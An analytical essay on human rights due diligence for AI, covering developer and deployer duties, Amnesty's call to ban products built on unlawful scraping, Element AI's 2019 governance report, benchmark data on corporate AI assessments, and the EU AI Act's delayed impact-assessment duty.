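Suppose the bank replaced its credit model with a general-purpose chatbot that read applications and recommended decisions. The chatbot's developer could test whether changing an applicant's name changed the recommendation, but it could not calculate the refusal rates for groups A and B, because only the bank would have the applications and repayment records. It makes sense for each company to assess what it knows and controls. The developer should anticipate lending, since it is an obvious use. It should also test for serious and foreseeable misuse, tell deployers about the model's limits and warn them when it changes. The bank should test the model on its own applicants and report faults.

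Many developers rely on usage policies that tell customers to behave responsibly. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026), a briefing on generative AI published in May, criticises such policies for shifting the burden to users when nobody enforces them. According to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, said at a B-Tech panel in July 2026 that companies already had the due diligence framework they needed and that the problem was putting it into practice. That is only partly true for general-purpose models, because the existing framework leaves considerable room for developers and deployers to blame each other.

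### When the training data is the harm

Amnesty goes further in its briefing *Violations in the Shell*, calling on states to ban standalone generative AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, that developers built through unlawful web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. The products Amnesty examined include ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney.

Amnesty bases its argument on the right to privacy, which still protects information that people have shared in public. Bulk scraping collects personal data without people's knowledge or consent, and Amnesty considers this indiscriminate collection a disproportionate interference with that right. It compares the practice to building a facial recognition database.

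The comparison is imperfect because a facial recognition database exists to identify people, while a language model's developer mostly wants the model to learn general patterns. The model may still memorise and reveal personal details, so the intrusion is real, but its purpose affects whether it is proportionate. The proposed ban would also, oddly, cover a chatbot but not a word processor with an optional AI feature, even if both relied on the same scraped data.

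European data protection authorities take a less absolute view. Their joint board, the EDPB, released its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation in July. Under the draft, a company may be able to scrape personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data for that purpose, and shows that people's interests and rights do not outweigh its own. Safeguards include skipping certain websites, filtering out some kinds of data, and deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible. Using sensitive data, such as health information, is prohibited unless an exception applies.

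Amnesty defines unlawful scraping as mass collection without safeguards against taking personal data without consent, so the ban would not apply to a developer that reliably kept such data out. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem, and differ mainly on whether a company can ever justify taking personal data without consent.

Due diligence could therefore fix much of the problem in a future model, because the developer can still choose its sources and filters. It can do less for an existing model. The developer can delete the raw data and block answers that reveal personal details, but reliably removing the data's influence would usually mean retraining the model. Amnesty suggests small, specialised models as an alternative. These would suit some tasks but cannot replace a general-purpose model for most of its users.

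If a developer cannot build a product without violating people's rights, due diligence should end in a decision not to build it. The Toronto Declaration already applies that rule to deployment, so Amnesty is consistent in asking for both a ban and due diligence. In 2026, the UN human rights office took a similar position on governments' own use of AI. It said that if states cannot mitigate the risks, they should refrain from deploying certain systems or prohibit particular uses, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

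The difficulty is that companies carry out their own due diligence. Microsoft told Amnesty International that it had hired an independent firm to assess the human rights effects of its generative AI products, from development to deployment. Such a study can lead to better filters or a safer release. But a company is unlikely to conclude that its main product should not exist, so a regulator or court would need the power to make that decision.

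## The Element AI report and what became of its proposals

In late 2019 Element AI, where Elsayed-Ali then worked, published *Closing the Human Rights Gap in AI Governance*. The report recommended that governments phase in mandatory human rights due diligence, a step that his 2018 articles had not spelled out.

### A workshop in Bellagio

The workshop behind the report took place in October 2019, during a month of AI events that the Rockefeller Foundation held at Bellagio, Italy. The foundation, Element AI and the Mozilla Foundation invited specialists in human rights, law, ethics, public policy and technology. The Rockefeller Foundation (2019) explained the motive soon afterwards. Researchers at ETH Zurich had found more than 80 AI ethics frameworks from the previous five years, and the foundation thought these often duplicated one another and gave regulators no legal basis to work from.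 Human rights seemed more promising, but few people could say what a human rights approach to AI would look like in practice. The participants discussed what an impact assessment of an AI product would contain, and whether regulators understood both AI and human rights well enough to write good rules.

Element AI released the report at that year's Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. This account relies on summaries of the report by the Rockefeller Foundation, Giving Compass and the Danish organisation DataEthics. DataEthics' *How To Tackle Human Rights In The Age of Data and AI* has the most complete list of the proposals.

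None of the summaries names an author. The Rockefeller Foundation credits the recommendations to Element AI, which drew them up from the discussion. An undated World Economic Forum profile, *Philip Dawson*, lists Dawson as the company's public policy lead, working on data and AI governance. That makes Dawson a plausible author, but the profile does not mention the report. There is no evidence that Elsayed-Ali wrote any of it or attended the workshop, though the report's proposals are consistent with Elsayed-Ali's articles.

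The "human rights gap" of the title is in effect the difference between the human rights standards that governments and businesses already acknowledge and the way companies design, develop and deploy AI. New rights would do little to close this gap, so most of the recommendations concern procedures, institutions and money.

### Due diligence in stages

Element AI wanted governments to start with model frameworks for due diligence and impact assessments, along with sector-specific codes of conduct that auditors could check. Legal requirements for public bodies and private companies would follow.

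This order makes practical sense because if a law requires an impact assessment before anyone has agreed what one should contain, each company can decide for itself. In the earlier credit model example, a general framework might only require the developer to look for discrimination. A code for lenders could specify which error rates to compare between groups and how to report them, so that an auditor could repeat the calculation.

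The weak point is the move from codes to law, for which the summaries give no date or triggering event. A government could spend years on the codes, and companies that opposed a law would have an incentive to prolong the discussion.

Governments can act sooner through public purchasing, because they can set terms for their own contracts without regulating the whole market. They have the most leverage before they sign. The Rockefeller Foundation lists a human rights impact assessment as a requirement whenever the public sector buys AI tools, and the UN Guiding Principles already ask governments to use their purchasing power in this way. The rule would protect people who cannot go elsewhere, such as welfare claimants, but not people harmed by AI that private companies buy, such as a bank's faulty credit model.

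### A Centre of Expertise and public money

Each country would also set up an independent Centre of Expertise on AI. It would first work out how existing laws apply to AI and where they need changing. It would then advise and train government departments and regulators, and work with companies, civil society and international organisations. Sharing specialists makes sense because a human rights commission may know discrimination law well but have nobody who can examine a model.

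But Element AI also gave the centre a possible role in oversight. If the centre helped a company design its assessment and later judged the result, it would be evaluating its own work, so it would need to keep the two roles separate.

Element AI also asked governments to directly fund work on making AI more transparent, explainable and accountable in important sectors. Companies probably invest too little in this on their own. For example, a bank gains little from software that explains a refusal clearly, but the applicant may gain a lot, including grounds for an appeal. Element AI could also have benefited from the proposal, since it sold AI and could have competed for the funds.

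### Data trusts

Another recommendation was to fund pilots of data trusts, which Element AI had explored with Nesta, a British innovation foundation, at a workshop in December 2018.

In an ordinary legal trust, one person gives an asset to a trustee, who must manage it for the benefit of others. Element AI and Nesta's *Data Trusts* applies this arrangement to data. The trustee has duties of loyalty, prudence and diligence. If someone alleges harm, the trustee has to show that it acted in the beneficiaries' interests, which is much easier for a victim than having to prove that it didn't.

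Two academics, Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, proposed that people pool their data and choose among trusts with different terms. A driver who objects to a ride-sharing platform's data policy can usually only leave. A trust acting for thousands of drivers could refuse to let the platform train self-driving cars on their data unless it paid them.

Element AI and Nesta pointed out that the trust would need many members to have that kind of bargaining power. They also noted that some data, such as genetic data, concerns several parties, who may disagree about withdrawing it, and that withdrawal may achieve little once a company has trained a model on the data.

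Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had proposed a "civic data trust" for a development in Toronto and chosen the terms itself. Participants felt strongly that this failed to correct the imbalance of power between the company and residents. A trust needs trustees and terms that the company collecting the data does not control.

A well-run trust could control who uses the data and for what purpose, but a lender with everyone's permission could still build a model that refuses good borrowers from one group.

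### Investors with more patience

Element AI proposed that investors support companies whose research budgets, corporate governance and timetables for returns allowed for responsible development. Investors would also fund research and public advocacy, and consider setting up a Responsible AI Fund for products that take longer to develop.

Start-ups seem to need this. At a panel in February 2026, Ankit Bose of NASSCOM, India's software industry association, said that start-ups tend to put governance aside while they build a product, hire a team and look for funding, according to Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action* (2026). Bose considered that unacceptable but said start-ups needed much more support. A fund could pay for testing before a product earns anything. It would have less effect on the largest companies, which can already afford the tests.

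### The sale of Element AI

Element AI was sold before it could test its own proposals. In November 2020, about a year after the report, the American business software company ServiceNow announced that it would buy the firm, mainly for its researchers and technology. There is no sign that Element AI ever published a human rights impact assessment of its own products, although it had recommended that companies commit to such assessments throughout the life of an AI system. It is fair to criticize the company for this, but it had little time to act on its recommendation.

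ServiceNow first reported AI principles in 2025, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*. The Alliance is a non-profit that compares large companies' social and environmental performance.

### What companies do voluntarily

The Alliance also has the most useful figures on voluntary commitment. It lists 2,000 companies that it considers especially influential, and its digital benchmark covers 200 of them, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024). The sample includes telecoms operators and hardware makers as well as software companies, so it is not a survey of leading AI developers.

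| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| AI principles | 77 |
| Respect for human rights within those principles | 41 |
| Commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| How it governs AI internally | 24 |
| Proof of comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI | 0 |

Some companies may have assessed AI products despite the zero. According to WikiRate, a platform that hosts the benchmark's data, a company must disclose that it carries out human rights impact assessments of its AI, and describe their scope, the people affected and the risks. It should also show that it consults people and monitors the effects throughout the system's life. Each company is marked yes or no, so one that does most of this still fails.

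Microsoft came closest by commissioning a study of technologies licensed to law enforcement agencies. Other companies said they carried out assessments but rarely disclosed what these covered or found, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the unpublished work is good.

Progress has also slowed. Nineteen companies reported AI principles for the first time in 2024 and nine in 2025, and 123 have yet to do so. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026), a coalition organised by the Alliance, whose investor members manage more than $11 trillion, has been pressing companies on AI and human rights. Some companies have persistently failed to respond. Element AI was right that investors could take an interest, but their interest has not yet led to an assessment that passes the Alliance's test.

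### The case for and against compulsion

Rikke Frank Jørgensen of the Danish Institute for Human Rights told DataEthics that there were essentially two options, self-regulation by companies or legislation by the state. Many people had long relied on self-regulation, and pressure for legislation was growing. Element AI's plan starts closer to self-regulation and ends with legislation.

It is reasonable to be suspicious when a company proposes rules for its own industry. The first stage of Element AI's proposal could give companies a large say in the codes that auditors would later apply. Governments could reduce that risk by having people outside the industry write the codes, including people from the groups most likely to suffer harm. Chatham House notes that technology companies have faced criticism for "ethics-washing", or using ethics to improve their reputation, and that a focus on ethics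 may reduce the appetite for legal regulation. That charge does not fit Element AI well, because it asked for legal regulation.

Small firms have a more serious objection, that a rule meant to restrain powerful companies could protect them from new competitors. If a proper assessment costs $100,000, it would take 10% of annual revenue at a company with $1 million in revenue, but only 0.01% at one with $1 billion.

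Chatham House replies that human rights create a level playing field and do not block innovation. This is partly right, because under a voluntary system a careful small firm pays for an assessment while its careless rival does not. Making assessments mandatory removes that disadvantage, but not the small firm's disadvantage against a giant. Model frameworks and public funding would help, the former by saving each firm the cost of inventing its own method. Exempting all small firms would be a mistake, because a tiny developer can sell a credit model to a very large bank.

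An assessment can also become a box-ticking exercise if a company hires a consultant, files a long document and sells the product unchanged. A law that requires only an assessment makes this easy, because the company doesn't have to act on what it finds. Audits help if the auditor can test the system as well as read the paperwork. Publication also helps, because affected people can point out what the company missed, but someone must still have the power to order changes.

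On balance, the case for mandatory assessments is strong where an AI system makes important decisions about people. Companies have had years to voluntarily produce assessments that outsiders can check, but the Alliance found no comprehensive ones among 200 large companies. For low-risk uses, the benefit is smaller and the cost to small firms matters more. Element AI's proposal to introduce the requirements in stages is sensible if the law sets the date of the final stage at the start.

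### European law

The European Union has shown that even a fixed date can change. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for certain financial decisions, including credit scoring. They must complete the assessment before deploying the system.

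The bank in the credit example would therefore have to carry out an assessment, but the developer would only have other duties under the Act, such as meeting standards for its training data. Element AI had wanted companies to assess their systems from the start of development, when changes are cheapest. The bank must also send its results to a regulator, but it does not have to publish the whole assessment.

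The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without an assessment.

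The delay came partly because technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The EU passed the law first and then found that companies lacked the detailed guidance they needed to follow it, which is some evidence for the order Element AI proposed. But without a law, the standards bodies would have had less reason to write the guidance.

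Under the 2026 changes, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, must produce a questionnaire for the assessments, including an automated tool. Organisations may also reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. These changes will make compliance quicker for a small lender, but they also make it easier to treat the assessments as a formality. A more clearly helpful change lets deployers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. The bank could use such data to check how its model treats different ethnic groups, for example, though the new provision does not oblige it to.

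Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real because they mainly bought time. That is true of the postponement, which leaves companies facing much the same duties later while the people they assess go without protection in the meantime.

The AI Office is also the nearest European equivalent to Element AI's Centre of Expertise. For the systems it supervises, it can order access, appoint outside experts and impose fines. It has more power than the Centre described in Element AI's summaries, but less independence because it is part of the European Commission.

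The EU's separate due diligence directive covers human rights and the environment in general. Under changes that EU negotiators agreed in December 2025, it will apply from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. The largest technology companies qualify, but Element AI would have been far too small. The directive also concentrates on a company's own operations and suppliers, and largely leaves out what customers do with its products, where much of the harm from AI occurs.

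Nothing in the record shows that Element AI's report influenced either law.

### OECD guidance and the UN resolution

Outside the EU, the main international instruments remain voluntary for companies. The OECD has due diligence guidance for AI, which builds on its guidelines for multinational enterprises. Governments that adopt those guidelines must run an office that hears complaints about companies. The office can mediate and publish its conclusions, but it cannot force a company to pay compensation or withdraw a product. B-Tech, the UN project that Element AI urged companies and governments to support, has developed a toolkit for considering human rights throughout the life of an AI system, according to Research ICT Africa.

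On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it. The law professor Yuval Shany explains in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* that it is the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. The resolution reaffirms that international law applies to AI from design to use, and calls on states to take appropriate measures against harm to human rights.

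The resolution's call for due diligence and impact assessments carries less weight because it appears in the preamble, which sets out the background, rather than in the 23 operative paragraphs, which contain the Council's requests. Council resolutions also do not bind companies. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

Civil society groups' reaction was also mixed. In the International Service for Human Rights' *HRC63* (2026), they welcomed the resolution's attention to economic and social rights and to the environment, but regretted that it included too little on surveillance and the freedoms of assembly and association. They also wanted stronger language on historically marginalised groups.

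The Council will discuss AI again in June 2027, and the UN human rights office must report back in about a year, according to La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026).
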